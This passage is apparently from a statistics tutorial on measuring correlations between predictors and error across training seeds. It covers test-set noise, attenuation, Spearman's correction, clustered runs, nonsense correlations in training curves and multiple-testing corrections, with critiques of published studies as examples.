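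The predicted variance is smaller than the binomial formula e(1 − e)/N, which treats every image as having the same error rate e. Many images are easy for every network, and nearly every network gets some others wrong. Neither group adds much to the differences between runs. For the 64-epoch runs, the binomial formula gives a variance about 2.5 times too large. If errors are independent, the formula still sets an upper limit of √(e(1 − e)/N) on the standard deviation of test-set noise across seeds, so a much larger observed spread means that the models really differ. The limit for Picard's networks is 0.30 points, and the observed spread is 0.23, so that spread is no evidence that some seeds are better than others.

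For two-class tasks, Jordan derived a sharper formula by assuming that the networks are calibrated as a group, meaning that when 30 per cent of runs label a set of images "cat", about 30 per cent of those images are cats. If a share q of runs calls an image positive, a run is then wrong with average probability 2q(1 − q). The variance between runs on that image is half this, q(1 − q). Averaged over the test set, this gives a noise variance of e/(2N), where e is the error rate and N is the number of test examples. The formula closely matched the observed spread in 511 two-class tasks built from CIFAR-10 (R² = 0.996). A researcher can therefore estimate the noise from a single run. With an error of 10 per cent on 2,000 test examples, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between equally good models.

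### Which random choices matter

Before this work, researchers usually asked which source of randomness causes the variance. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source at a time, with 200 seeds each, on five tasks in vision, language and biology. Resampling the data produced the most variance. The initial weights generally produced less than half as much, and the order of the training examples and rerunning an automated hyperparameter search each produced about as much as the initial weights. The binomial formula fitted the effect of resampling well because resampling also changed the test examples.

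The variances from initial weights, data order and augmentation do not add up to the total. Jordan examined this with 4,000 runs per condition. In one-epoch training, varying only one source gave 25 to 40 per cent less variance than varying all three. After 64 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 per cent, against 0.160 per cent for all three. Summers and Dinneen's finding that the source hardly matters therefore holds for long training but not for short. A correlation test depends on how much of the total variance is real.

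### What a noisy error does to a correlation

Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that reflects real differences. For test-set error across seeds, it is the distribution-wise variance divided by the test-set variance, or about 1/20 for the 64-epoch networks. Independent noise does not change the covariance between predictor and error on average, but it increases their standard deviations, by which the correlation coefficient divides that covariance. The coefficient therefore shrinks, an effect called attenuation:

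observed ρ = true ρ × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

A predictor that measured distribution-wise error perfectly would have a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1, but its expected correlation with measured error would be only √(1/20), or 0.22. A researcher would need about 155 runs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of that size at the 5 per cent level, by a formula that a later section explains. If the true correlation is 0.7 and the predictor's reliability is 0.8, the expected correlation falls to 0.14 and the number of runs needed rises to about 400.

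The reliabilities below follow from standard deviations that Jordan reports. The BERT rows cover two sizes of BERT, an older language model, each fine-tuned in 1,000 runs to recognise paraphrases. The last column is the expected correlation for a perfect predictor.

| Training and test set | SD of test-set error | SD of distribution-wise error | Reliability | Ceiling on r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
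| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.118 | 0.034 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| BERT-base fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| BERT-large fine-tuning | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

A larger test set raises the highest correlation a predictor can be expected to reach, because the noise variance is inversely proportional to the test set's size. For the 64-epoch networks, a test set 19 times as large (190,000 images) would give a reliability of 0.5. A perfect predictor of the real differences between seeds would then have an expected correlation of 0.71, and about 14 runs would be enough to detect it. But those differences would still have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, which few users of the model would care about.

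Attenuation also makes a null result harder to interpret. When a predictor shows no correlation with error across 20 converged seeds, the predictor may be useless, or the seeds may have almost no real differences in error for it to predict.

The predictor can be unreliable too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines 34 measures of the quality of sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a network's internal activity into interpretable features. The study compared several variants of the tool, each trained with three seeds, and only nine measures ranked the same variant best with every seed. The paper acknowledges that three seeds give at best a rough estimate of reliability. But a researcher who correlates such a measure with error across configurations trained with one seed each should expect noise in both the measure and the error to attenuate the correlation.

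### Noise that the predictor and the error share

The attenuation formula assumes that the noise in the predictor is independent of the noise in the error. If the two are correlated, the formula gains a second term. Writing R for reliability,

observed ρ = true ρ × √(R_X × R_Y) + noise correlation × √((1 − R_X)(1 − R_Y))

The second term matters most when reliability is low. Suppose the predictor is the model's average margin of confidence in the correct answer, computed on the same test images as the error. A network that happens to get some borderline images right will also have higher margins on them. If both reliabilities are 0.05 and the noise correlation is −0.8, the expected correlation is −0.76 even when the true correlation is zero. Adding seeds or replicating the study on the same test images will only make this correlation more statistically significant.

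The two halves of Jordan's test set are an extreme example, since error on one half correlates perfectly with itself but barely correlates with error on the other half. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to compute the predictor and the error on different images. Predictors that use no test data, such as weight norm, don't have the problem. For converged seeds of a standard classifier, a reported correlation far above the ceiling in the table is therefore probably due to chance or shared noise.

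Two measurements from the same training run can also share that run's noise. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, studied two scores for how difficult a training example is. EL2N is the size of the model's prediction error early in training, and dynamic uncertainty is how much the probability of the correct class fluctuates between epochs. The scores are correlated across examples rather than seeds, so variation between seeds is noise here. On CIFAR-100, the noise in two scores from the same run had a correlation of 0.28. In a simulation with two seeds, a noise correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation by 0.15, and a noise correlation of 0.6 raised it by 0.29.

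The same problem arises when comparing configurations with one run each, because an unlucky seed can make both the sharpness and the error of its configuration unusually high. Li and Ni avoid this by taking the two measurements from different seeds. For configurations, that would mean measuring sharpness on one run of a configuration and error on another run of it. This does not work for a correlation across seeds, because both measurements have to describe the same model.

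### Dividing by the reliability

Since noise shrinks a correlation by a known factor, it seems natural to divide by that factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed this correction in 1904:

corrected r = observed r / √(estimated R_X × estimated R_Y)

The correction can fail because the reliabilities are also estimates. Li and Ni applied it to their two difficulty scores within each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, using about 500 examples per class and averages over two seeds. In 70 classes the size of the corrected correlation was above one, which is impossible for a true correlation, and in one class it reached about 24,000.

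Some estimated reliabilities in that experiment were close to zero or negative. The estimate is one minus the ratio of the disagreement between seeds on the same example to the differences between examples' averages. When the true reliability is low, this ratio is near one, and sampling error can push it above or below one. With an observed correlation of 0.3 and estimated reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.05, the corrected correlation is 2.1. If the second reliability estimate had been 0.0005, the corrected correlation would have been 21.

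Using separate seeds for the correlation and for the reliabilities does not solve this. Li and Ni proved that, under mild conditions, the correction's mean squared error is still infinite, because the denominator can still land arbitrarily close to zero. Their alternative has three steps:

1. Test whether each reliability is significantly above zero.
2. If either test fails, report the uncorrected correlation and state that no correction was possible.
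3. If both succeed, divide by upper confidence bounds for the reliabilities instead of the estimates, and cut off any result beyond ±1.

The upper bounds make the correction smaller and therefore conservative. On all 50,000 training examples, with the two scores taken from different seeds, the method corrected a correlation of 0.64 to 0.88. Another estimator gave 0.93, but the true value is unknown for real data.

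The method helps little with a handful of runs. In simulations with a reliability of 0.2 and three measurements per unit, it made no correction 94 per cent of the time with 20 units and 87 per cent of the time with 50. With 500 units, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. In a correlation across seeds, each run is a unit, and hardly anyone has 500 runs. The attenuation formula is therefore more useful for planning an experiment than for correcting its result. The correction also adds no evidence that a relationship exists, because dividing a coefficient and its standard error by the same number does not change the p-value.

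### Where seeds really differ

The low ceiling applies when training is stable and the test data resemble the training data. Otherwise, real differences between seeds can be large.

**Short or unstable training.** In the table, the four-epoch networks and BERT-large both have a reliability of 0.86. Some BERT-large runs fail badly, and accuracy can differ by more than 15 points between runs. A high learning rate has a milder effect. When Jordan doubled the best learning rate for the CIFAR-10 network, the standard deviation of test-set accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 per cent, but the distribution-wise variance increased fivefold.

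More recent work on fine-tuning has found the same instability. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 tasks. Accuracy had a spread of 0.07 points on a large data set of duplicate questions but 18 points on RTE, a small data set about whether one sentence implies another. They did not separate out test-set noise, but with RTE's 277 test examples it could account for at most about 3 points.

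In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three training seeds of one method for teaching a model mathematics scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on the same benchmark. Sampling new answers from a single trained model typically moved scores by only 0.006 on large benchmarks. That figure excludes the noise from the choice of questions, which is at most about 0.02 with 500 questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) finds that the spread between fine-tuning runs is roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark. If both figures describe the same kind of interval, at least three quarters of the variance between runs is real.

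For such models, the differences between seeds may not follow a bell curve. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained agents to operate a computer, and on the hardest task about 40 per cent of runs scored near 0.09 and the rest near 0.80. (The paper says that a test on ten seeds rejects a single peak, but the p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.) A correlation across such runs mostly measures whether the predictor separates successful runs from failed ones.

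*The FID Lottery* evaluates image generators by FID, a score that compares generated images with real ones. Over 25 training seeds, the standard deviation of FID was 0.438 between models and 0.137 between batches of images from the same model, so the reliability of a single measurement is about 0.9. Generating ten times as many images would hardly help, because most of the variance comes from training.

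**Shifted test data.** Jordan also trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet. The distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.034 per cent when they were tested on the usual validation set and 0.071 per cent on a newer set intended to match it. It was much higher on three sets that differ from the training data: 0.179 per cent for objects in unusual positions and settings, 0.181 per cent for artistic renditions and 0.257 per cent for sketches.

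A network that did well on one shifted set did not generally do well on the others. Accuracy on sketches had a correlation of about 0.37 with accuracy on renditions, many of which are sketches themselves, but almost no correlation with accuracy on the unusual objects. So seeds do differ in predictable ways on shifted data, but a predictor that correlates with accuracy on one shifted set may not correlate with accuracy on another.

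**Certified robustness.** A network is certifiably robust on an input if a proof shows that no change to the input below a given size can alter the network's answer. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and ten to detect frost in images of Mars, then tried to certify each network on 100 test inputs. Accuracy on the digits had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, while the share of certified inputs averaged 54.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

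The contrast arises partly because training stopped once test accuracy reached a fixed threshold, which forces the accuracies together. But the variation in robustness on the digits is certainly real. Test-set noise with 100 inputs is at most 5 points, and the share certified among the first 50 inputs correlated with the share among the other 50 at 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the size of the change.

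For the Mars images, the correlations between halves ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Le and Cao conclude that the advantage of a lucky seed carries over only weakly on this data set. Ten runs are too few to establish this, since the 95 per cent Fisher interval for a correlation of 0.31 is −0.40 to 0.79. With only fifty inputs, noise in each half also lowers the correlation, even if the networks really differ.

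The evidence from pretraining small language models is mixed, and most studies do not separate real differences between seeds from test-set noise. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that benchmark accuracy varies by 2 to 4 points between seeds in models with 1.3 billion parameters. On a 1,000-question test with accuracy near 50 per cent, test-set noise alone can have a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points, so models of equal quality could differ by that much.

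Other studies found smaller differences between seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), average scores over a set of tasks ranged from 54.0 to 54.5 across three seeds, no more than the usual variation between checkpoints. On a grammar test the range was 1.6 points, enough to change the sign of the effect under study. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web data, with five seeds for each. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.004 on an average score of 0.154, and the difference between the two methods was three times that standard deviation.

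The study of 278 pretraining seeds described earlier provides better evidence of real differences. It found a correlation of −0.41 between pretraining loss and later generalisation. Measurement noise weakens correlations, so if the two measurements share no noise, the reliability of the generalisation score is at least 0.41², or about 0.17. That is several times higher than for converged CIFAR-10 classifiers.

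*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection of this kind, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was largely stable, except in two runs of the largest model, where the loss suddenly spiked and final accuracy was unusually low.

Van der Wal and colleagues also tried to predict each run's final accuracy from its training history. They used statistics of the weights to assign every checkpoint to one of five states, then regressed final accuracy on the number of checkpoints in each state. R² was 0.99 for the largest model and 0.75, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.03 for the four smaller sizes.

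The five counts always add up to the number of checkpoints, so the regression has four free predictors for ten runs. Four useless predictors would give an average R² of 0.44, and significance at the 5 per cent level requires about 0.81, which none of the smaller models reaches. The R² of 0.99 depends heavily on the two failed runs, so it shows that the training history can identify a failure, not that it can rank the eight healthy runs. Even the failures became predictable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

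## Which observations count as independent

The n in a correlation test is the number of independent observations, which is often much smaller than the number of rows in the data. Suppose a researcher has 20 answers from a language model and, for each answer, two matrices recording how strongly each sentence influences the others. One matrix is based on the model's output probabilities and the other on the text it goes on to write. Each matrix has about 10,000 entries, and the researcher wants to know whether the two kinds of influence are correlated.

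The direction of the correlation varies from answer to answer, but all 10,000 entries of an answer share it. Suppose it is positive in 11 answers and negative in 9. Twenty fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly 82 per cent of the time, so there is no evidence of a general relationship. Pooling the entries gives 200,000 data points, about 110,000 supporting a positive correlation and 90,000 a negative one. Wrongly treating these points as independent would put the split 45 standard deviations from an even one.

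Pseudoreplication means counting related observations as if they were independent. The remedy here is to compute one correlation per answer and count each answer as one observation. If 18 of the 20 correlations were positive, the p-value would be 0.0004, which is strong evidence from 20 observations.

Pseudoreplication shrinks p-values because, for a given correlation, the t statistic grows roughly with the square root of n. Ten runs with a correlation of 0.5 have a p-value of 0.14. If a researcher enters each run four times, the correlation is still 0.5, but the p-value falls to 0.001 because the test treats the data as 40 independent observations. Related observations are rarely exact copies, so the p-value usually shrinks less in practice, but for the same reason.

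A researcher can find the independent unit by asking what they would have to repeat to check the claim on fresh data. A claim about a training procedure requires new runs, one about pretraining requires new pretrained models, and one about tasks in general requires new tasks. The same data set can therefore have a different n for each claim.

### Runs that share a pretrained model

MultiBERTs is a public collection of 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained with its own seed. It includes five fine-tuning runs of each copy, or 125 runs in all. Runs that start from the same pretrained model form a cluster, and their errors tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike they are:

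ICC = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the correlation between two runs from the same cluster. An ICC of 0 means that such runs are no more alike than runs from different clusters, and an ICC of 1 means that they are identical.

Clustering makes an average less precise. With N runs in clusters of k, and a total variance of σ² per run,

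variance of the mean = (σ²/N) × (1 + (k − 1) ICC)

The factor in the second bracket is the design effect. Dividing N by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would estimate the mean equally well:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (k − 1) ICC)

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* reports an ICC of 0.38 for the pretraining seed on two of the collection's tasks, film-review sentiment and sentence inference. The 125 runs are then equivalent to 125/2.52, or about 50 independent runs. On RTE, the small data set where fine-tuning is unstable, the ICC is only 0.13 and the effective sample size is 82. Further fine-tuning runs soon stop helping, because with an ICC of 0.38, even an unlimited number from the same 25 pretrained models would be equivalent to only 25/0.38, or 66 independent runs.

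If the predictor is fixed at pretraining, as the final pretraining loss is, the 125 runs contain only 25 values of it. The researcher should then average the five errors in each cluster and test the correlation across the 25 pairs. A test that treated all 125 runs as independent would give a false positive about 23 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

The extra fine-tuning runs are still useful because they make each of the 25 errors more reliable. The error of one run measures the pretrained model's contribution with a reliability of 0.38, while the average of five has a reliability of 0.75. This raises the ceiling on the expected correlation from 0.62 to 0.87. But using n = 50 with the 25 averages would count this benefit twice.

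A predictor measured after fine-tuning can vary within a cluster as well as between clusters. Less information is then lost, and a mixed-effects model can estimate both levels together. The equivalence-testing paper avoids the problem in its main analysis by using one fine-tuning seed for all 25 pretrained models. It also sensibly requires a run to include every random stage that the methods under comparison would repeat. By this rule, 25 fine-tuning runs of a single checkpoint are 25 observations about fine-tuning that checkpoint but only one observation about pretraining.

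A larger collection can contain fewer independent units. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) tests measures of how similar two networks' internal representations are. One of its benchmarks, which Ding and colleagues created in 2021, has 100 BERT models built from 10 pretraining seeds and 10 fine-tuning seeds. If the ICC were again 0.38, the 100 models would give as much information about average accuracy as about 23 independent models. For a predictor fixed at pretraining, n would be 10, the number of pretraining seeds.

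On one test of unusual inputs, the paper's best measure had a rank correlation of 0.41 with accuracy differences, and the best existing measure had 0.24. (The paper labels 0.41 as Kendall τ and 0.29 as Spearman, but the labels are probably swapped, since τ is usually closer to zero.) With 100 independent models, a Spearman coefficient of 0.41 has a p-value of about 0.00002. If the predictor depended only on the pretraining seed and the ICC were 0.38, the p-value would be about 0.05. These representations depend on both seeds, so the correct p-value is probably between the two, and the new measure's lead is less certain than it would be with 100 independent models.

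In another benchmark, Khandaita and Gerken compare ten models per architecture that differ only in the seed. They compute the similarity of all 45 pairs and correlate it with the pairs' differences in accuracy or output. Each model belongs to nine pairs, so one unusual model can affect a fifth of the data. The ten models are the independent units. A valid permutation test shuffles the models and recomputes all 45 accuracy differences each time, because shuffling the pairs separately would treat them as independent.

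### Fifty seeds, eight tasks

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers, built to contain the right one with a chosen probability such as 90 per cent. Coverage, the actual share of sets that contain the right answer, can fall when the data change. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained 50 models with different seeds on each of eight supply-chain tasks whose data changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Average coverage fell by 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Lee proposes predicting this drop from concentration, the share of a model's total feature importance that belongs to its most important feature.

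Lee tests whether coverage fell on a particular task by comparing it before and after the change across the 50 seeds. This is reasonable if the claim concerns retraining on the same data. To test whether concentration predicts the size of the fall, Lee averages over seeds and correlates the two across the eight tasks, which gives a Spearman coefficient of 0.833 (p = 0.010). The same coefficient over 400 independent models would have had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

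Lee also calculates an effective sample size. The ICC of the coverage drops within tasks is 0.675, so the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.675 = 34.1 and the 400 models are equivalent to 11.7 independent observations. Because 11.7 exceeds eight, Lee concludes that the eight tasks are "meaningfully independent observations". This does not follow, because the effective sample size would be at least eight however closely related the tasks were. The ICC cannot exceed 1, so the design effect cannot exceed 50, the number of models per task, and the effective sample size cannot be less than 400 / 50 = 8.

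The ICC measures how similar the seeds are within a task. It doesn't measure whether the tasks are independent of each other, and they may not be, because all eight come from one data set. Two of them predict the same delivery terms, once for whole orders and once for individual items. Two of the three tasks with the largest falls also have the same most important feature, a document number. For a claim about supply-chain tasks in general, the effective sample size is probably below eight.

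Lee treats a larger comparison as the main result. It adds eight tasks from other fields and gives a coefficient of 0.853 over 16 tasks. This is better evidence, but half of the tasks still come from the original data set. For a claim about new fields, those eight tasks count as one observation, so the comparison has nine independent observations.

### Why unrelated time series correlate

Checkpoints from one run form a time series, in which each value depends on earlier ones. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule showed that two unrelated time series are often strongly correlated, and called this a nonsense correlation.

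The standard example is a pair of independent random walks. Each walk starts at zero and adds a new random step at each point in time, so every value contains all the earlier steps. Over any stretch, a walk tends to drift up, drift down or make one or two broad swings. Two independent walks often drift in the same or opposite directions, which gives a strong positive or negative correlation. A longer series does not fix this, because random walks have the same kinds of broad swings at every scale.

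*Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) shows that rank coefficients have the same problem. As the series gets longer, the standard deviation of Spearman's coefficient settles at about 0.471 instead of shrinking towards zero. Kendall's settles at 0.328, and earlier work gives 0.49 for Pearson's. In simulations with 2,000 time points, Pearson's coefficient was beyond ±0.5 in 39.7 per cent of pairs, Spearman's in 36.8 per cent and Kendall's in 13.8 per cent. Kendall's lower figures don't make its usual test any more reliable.

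Five independent observations give Pearson's coefficient almost exactly this spread, with 39 per cent of coefficients falling outside ±0.5. A correlation between two random walks with thousands of points is therefore about as reliable as one computed from five runs.

Standard tests assume independent observations, so their critical values shrink as the series gets longer. At 2,000 points, a Spearman coefficient beyond 0.044 is significant at the 5 per cent level. In the simulations, the usual Spearman and Kendall tests rejected the null hypothesis for about 94 per cent of the unrelated pairs. Xie and Zhu prove that this share approaches 100 per cent as the series grows. The same holds for exact rank tests, ordinary permutation tests and several common bootstraps, because shuffling or resampling individual time points destroys the order of the series.

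One could instead use critical values designed for random walks. In the simulations these were about 0.81 for Spearman and 0.60 for Kendall, and they brought the false-positive rate back to about 5 per cent. However, they are valid only if both series are random walks, and the corrected tests have little power. Xie and Zhu also construct two related walks that these tests cannot distinguish from unrelated ones, however long the series.

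### How far this applies to training curves

Training curves resemble random walks in that the weights at each checkpoint are the previous checkpoint's weights plus the updates in between, so a quantity computed from the weights depends on its earlier values. But the updates are not random steps around zero, because the optimiser pushes the loss down, usually quickly at first and then more slowly. Most learning-rate schedules also make the updates smaller towards the end. Test error often levels off and fluctuates around a plateau, so a weight norm that drifts throughout training is probably closer to a random walk than test error is late in training. The critical value of 0.81 therefore illustrates how strongly dependence between successive values can affect a correlation test, but it is not a threshold for checkpoints.

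On a plateau, the loss of information can be moderate. If the dependence between checkpoints fades steadily with distance, a standard approximation gives

effective number of checkpoints = n (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

where a and b are the correlations between neighbouring checkpoints in the two series. If both are 0.9, then 100 checkpoints are worth about 10, and if both are 0.5, they are worth 60. If either series has no memory, there is no loss. Even then, the effective number only supports claims about this one run. For a claim about the training procedure, n is still 1.

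Earlier in training, shared trends are usually a bigger problem than random wandering. If the weight norm rises at every checkpoint and the loss falls at every checkpoint, Spearman's coefficient is exactly −1, whether or not the two are otherwise related. With 30 checkpoints, an exact permutation test gives a p-value below 10⁻³². Almost any two quantities that change steadily during training would look significant on this test.

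Two series that share a trend can correlate strongly even when both are noisy. If a common trend accounts for 90 per cent of the variance of each series and the rest is unrelated noise, the expected Pearson correlation is 0.9. For that correlation over 30 checkpoints, the usual test gives a p-value of around 10⁻¹¹. That is about what Li and colleagues reported for representation dispersion and mathematics accuracy over 30 checkpoints of OLMo-7B. Dispersion may well matter, and their training intervention is separate evidence that it does, but the p-value adds no evidence because two unrelated quantities that both improve during training could have produced it.

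### Three ways of handling checkpoints

Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, trained small networks whose weights take only two values. They measured the complexity of the weights by estimating the length of the shortest program that could generate them, and compared this measure with entropy, which reflects only how often each local pattern occurs. For each of five network sizes, they trained up to 200 models on handwritten digits, smoothed the curves over epochs, and correlated complexity with training loss.

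The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling whole runs, which is the right unit. For a middle-sized network, the interval for the Pearson correlation was 0.90 to 0.92. This shows that new runs would give a similar correlation, but they would also share the trend, which the analysis did not remove. Smoothing increases the trend's influence on the correlation because it removes noise and leaves the trend.

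Sakabe and colleagues tested how much the trend can contribute by training the same network on random inputs with random labels, where it could only memorise. The correlation between complexity and loss was still 0.72 to 0.77. For entropy it was 0.76 to 0.80, compared with 0.69 to 0.74 on the real digits. A correlation above 0.7 can therefore arise without any structure in the data.

They rely instead on the fact that complexity has a stronger correlation than entropy on real digits but not on random data. This comparison is better evidence than the size of either correlation. However, the control runs lasted a fixed 15 epochs, while the digit runs stopped when validation loss stopped improving, so the curves also differ for reasons unrelated to the data.

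Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested whether a language model that improves on one test set unlike its training data also improves on others. They fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and measured accuracy on seven such test sets at each checkpoint. All the accuracies tend to rise as a model learns the task. To remove this common cause, they predicted each accuracy from accuracy on ordinary test data and then correlated the residuals.

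The remaining correlations were strongly positive for some models and strongly negative for others, even for the same two test sets, with no clear pattern by model size. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that success on one test set is a poor predictor of success on another. That may be right, but nonsense correlations can also be strong and unpredictable in sign. Adjusting for ordinary accuracy does not remove every trend over time, and the residuals at neighbouring checkpoints can still be correlated. With three runs per setting, it is difficult to tell the two explanations apart. It would be useful to check whether each correlation keeps its sign when the same model is fine-tuned with new seeds.

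*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* has the most careful analysis of the three. It uses a measure of how differently individual training examples affect the weights to predict the gap between training and validation accuracy, which grows during fine-tuning. The study computed a correlation within each of 90 runs, repeated this after removing trends, and counted runs instead of checkpoints as independent observations.

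| Treatment of each run's curves | Mean correlation | Runs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 90 of 90 |
| Linear trend removed | 0.772 | 89 of 90 |
| Quadratic trend removed | 0.468 | 82 of 90 |
| Logarithmic trend removed | 0.435 | 79 of 90 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.587 | 85 of 90 |

Removing a curved trend roughly halves the correlation. Much of the original 0.841 therefore came from the two curves having similar shapes. The correlation is still positive in most runs.

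The 90 runs are also clustered, with five runs for each of the 18 combinations of three language models and six tasks. The result would remain statistically significant even if each combination counted as only one observation. In the row with the fewest positive runs, 11 runs are not positive. A combination lacks a positive majority only if at least three of its five runs are not positive, so at most three combinations lack one and at least 15 of the 18 have one. A sign test, which treats each combination as a coin toss, then gives a p-value of at most 0.008. For a claim about new language models, however, the sample size is only three because the runs cover only three models.

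The sign test also assumes that unrelated curves are equally likely to correlate positively or negatively, which might not hold here. If both quantities change quickly at first and slowly later, in a way that the fitted trend does not capture, the residuals will be positively correlated in every run. One-epoch changes would also be positively correlated, because they would be large early and small late for both quantities. More runs of the same kind would not reveal this bias.

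### Keeping the independent unit intact

A researcher can treat each run as one observation, so that n is the number of runs. If the claim is about final error, they can correlate the predictor with the error across runs at one checkpoint chosen in advance, such as the last. If the claim is about how two quantities move together during training, they can compute one correlation per run and test whether the average differs from zero. With five runs, a two-sided sign test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, because even if all five correlations are positive, the p-value is 0.0625. With six runs, all positive, it is 0.031.

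**Differencing and detrending.** Differencing replaces each value with its change since the previous checkpoint. For random walks, this recovers the independent steps. In Xie and Zhu's simulations, the standard deviation of Pearson's correlation between the steps was about 0.1 at 100 time points and below 0.05 at 500, as expected for independent data. Differencing removes a straight-line trend from training curves but not a curved one, so it is worth fitting several trend shapes, as the study of 90 runs did.

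Differencing also amplifies measurement noise, because each change contains the noise of two measurements. Suppose real error typically changes by 0.1 points between checkpoints and each measurement has independent noise of 0.2 points. The variance of the real changes is 0.01 and the variance of the noise is 0.08, so the reliability of the measured changes is only 0.11. A weak correlation between such changes does not show that the quantities are unrelated. Comparing checkpoints further apart helps, but it leaves fewer changes to correlate.

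A permutation test remains valid for clustered data if it shuffles independent units. The 125 MultiBERTs runs come from 25 pretrained models, with five runs each. If the predictor is fixed at pretraining, the researcher shuffles its 25 values among the models and keeps each model's five errors together.

The same idea works for training curves. If several runs share a configuration and a schedule, the researcher can pair the predictor curve from one run with the error curve from another. Mismatched curves have the same typical shape but no direct connection. Suppose the average correlation is 0.90 for curves from the same run and 0.89 for mismatched curves. The shared shape then explains nearly all of the correlation, and the predictor gives little information about how the runs differ. With five runs there are 120 ways to match the curves, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/120,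 or 0.008. The test also accounts for curved trends, which differencing can fail to remove. Sakabe and colleagues' 200 runs per network would suit this test.

A test that permutes clusters is still limited by the number of clusters. With three pretrained models, the smallest possible two-sided p-value for a rank correlation is 0.33, even if the researcher fine-tunes each model a thousand times.

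## Testing many relationships at once

Correlation studies usually involve more than one test. Suppose a researcher measures five predictors at four layers and three checkpoints, compares each measurement with error on two data sets, and computes Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 360 tests. If each has a 5 per cent false-positive rate, an average of 18 will be significant even when no predictor is related to error.

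The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. If no relationship is real and the tests are independent, each test avoids a false positive with probability 0.95, and all m of them do so with probability 0.95^m. Therefore

family-wise error rate = 1 − 0.95^m

This is 23 per cent for five tests, 40 per cent for ten, 64 per cent for 20 and 95 per cent for 60.

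With five runs and 20 independent, useless predictors, the strongest Pearson correlation is beyond ±0.9 in 53 per cent of experiments. In 29 per cent, at least one predictor puts the five runs in exactly the right order or exactly the reverse.

### What dependence changes

Tests on the same runs are dependent in practice because real predictors overlap. For example, weight norms at neighbouring layers rise and fall together. Tests using the three coefficients are also dependent, since the coefficients usually agree. Sharing runs does not by itself make the tests dependent. If 20 normally distributed predictors are independent of each other and of the error, their correlations with the error are independent too.

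Dependence between tests doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it does change how they cluster. Twenty tests at the 5 per cent level produce one false positive on average, however closely related they are. If the 20 tests are copies of each other, 95 per cent of experiments have no false positives and 5 per cent have 20, so the family-wise error rate is 5 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for independent tests. Real sets of predictors usually fall between these two cases.

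False positives are more persuasive when they cluster. A predictor that is significant at six neighbouring layers may seem to have passed six independent tests, but if its values at those layers are nearly the same, one coincidence can produce all six results.

### Four ways to correct

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests must have a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05. This holds however the tests depend on each other, so Bonferroni always controls the family-wise error rate. Researchers often multiply each p-value by the number of tests instead and compare the result with 0.05, which is equivalent.

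With few runs, a correlation must be very strong to remain significant after correction for many tests. At n = 5 and m = 20, Pearson r must reach about 0.984, compared with 0.878 for a single test. For the same m, the required r falls to 0.84 with ten runs, 0.64 with 20 and 0.53 with 30. An exact two-sided rank test needs at least seven runs to reach significance, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.017 with five runs and 0.0028 with six.

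Holm's procedure also controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence, and it never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the ones before it are significant.

The thresholds can safely loosen. Suppose m₀ of the m predictors are useless. By the time the procedure reaches the first useless one, it has passed at most m − m₀ others, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ useless predictors has a p-value below 0.05/m₀ is at most 5 per cent, by the same addition as before.

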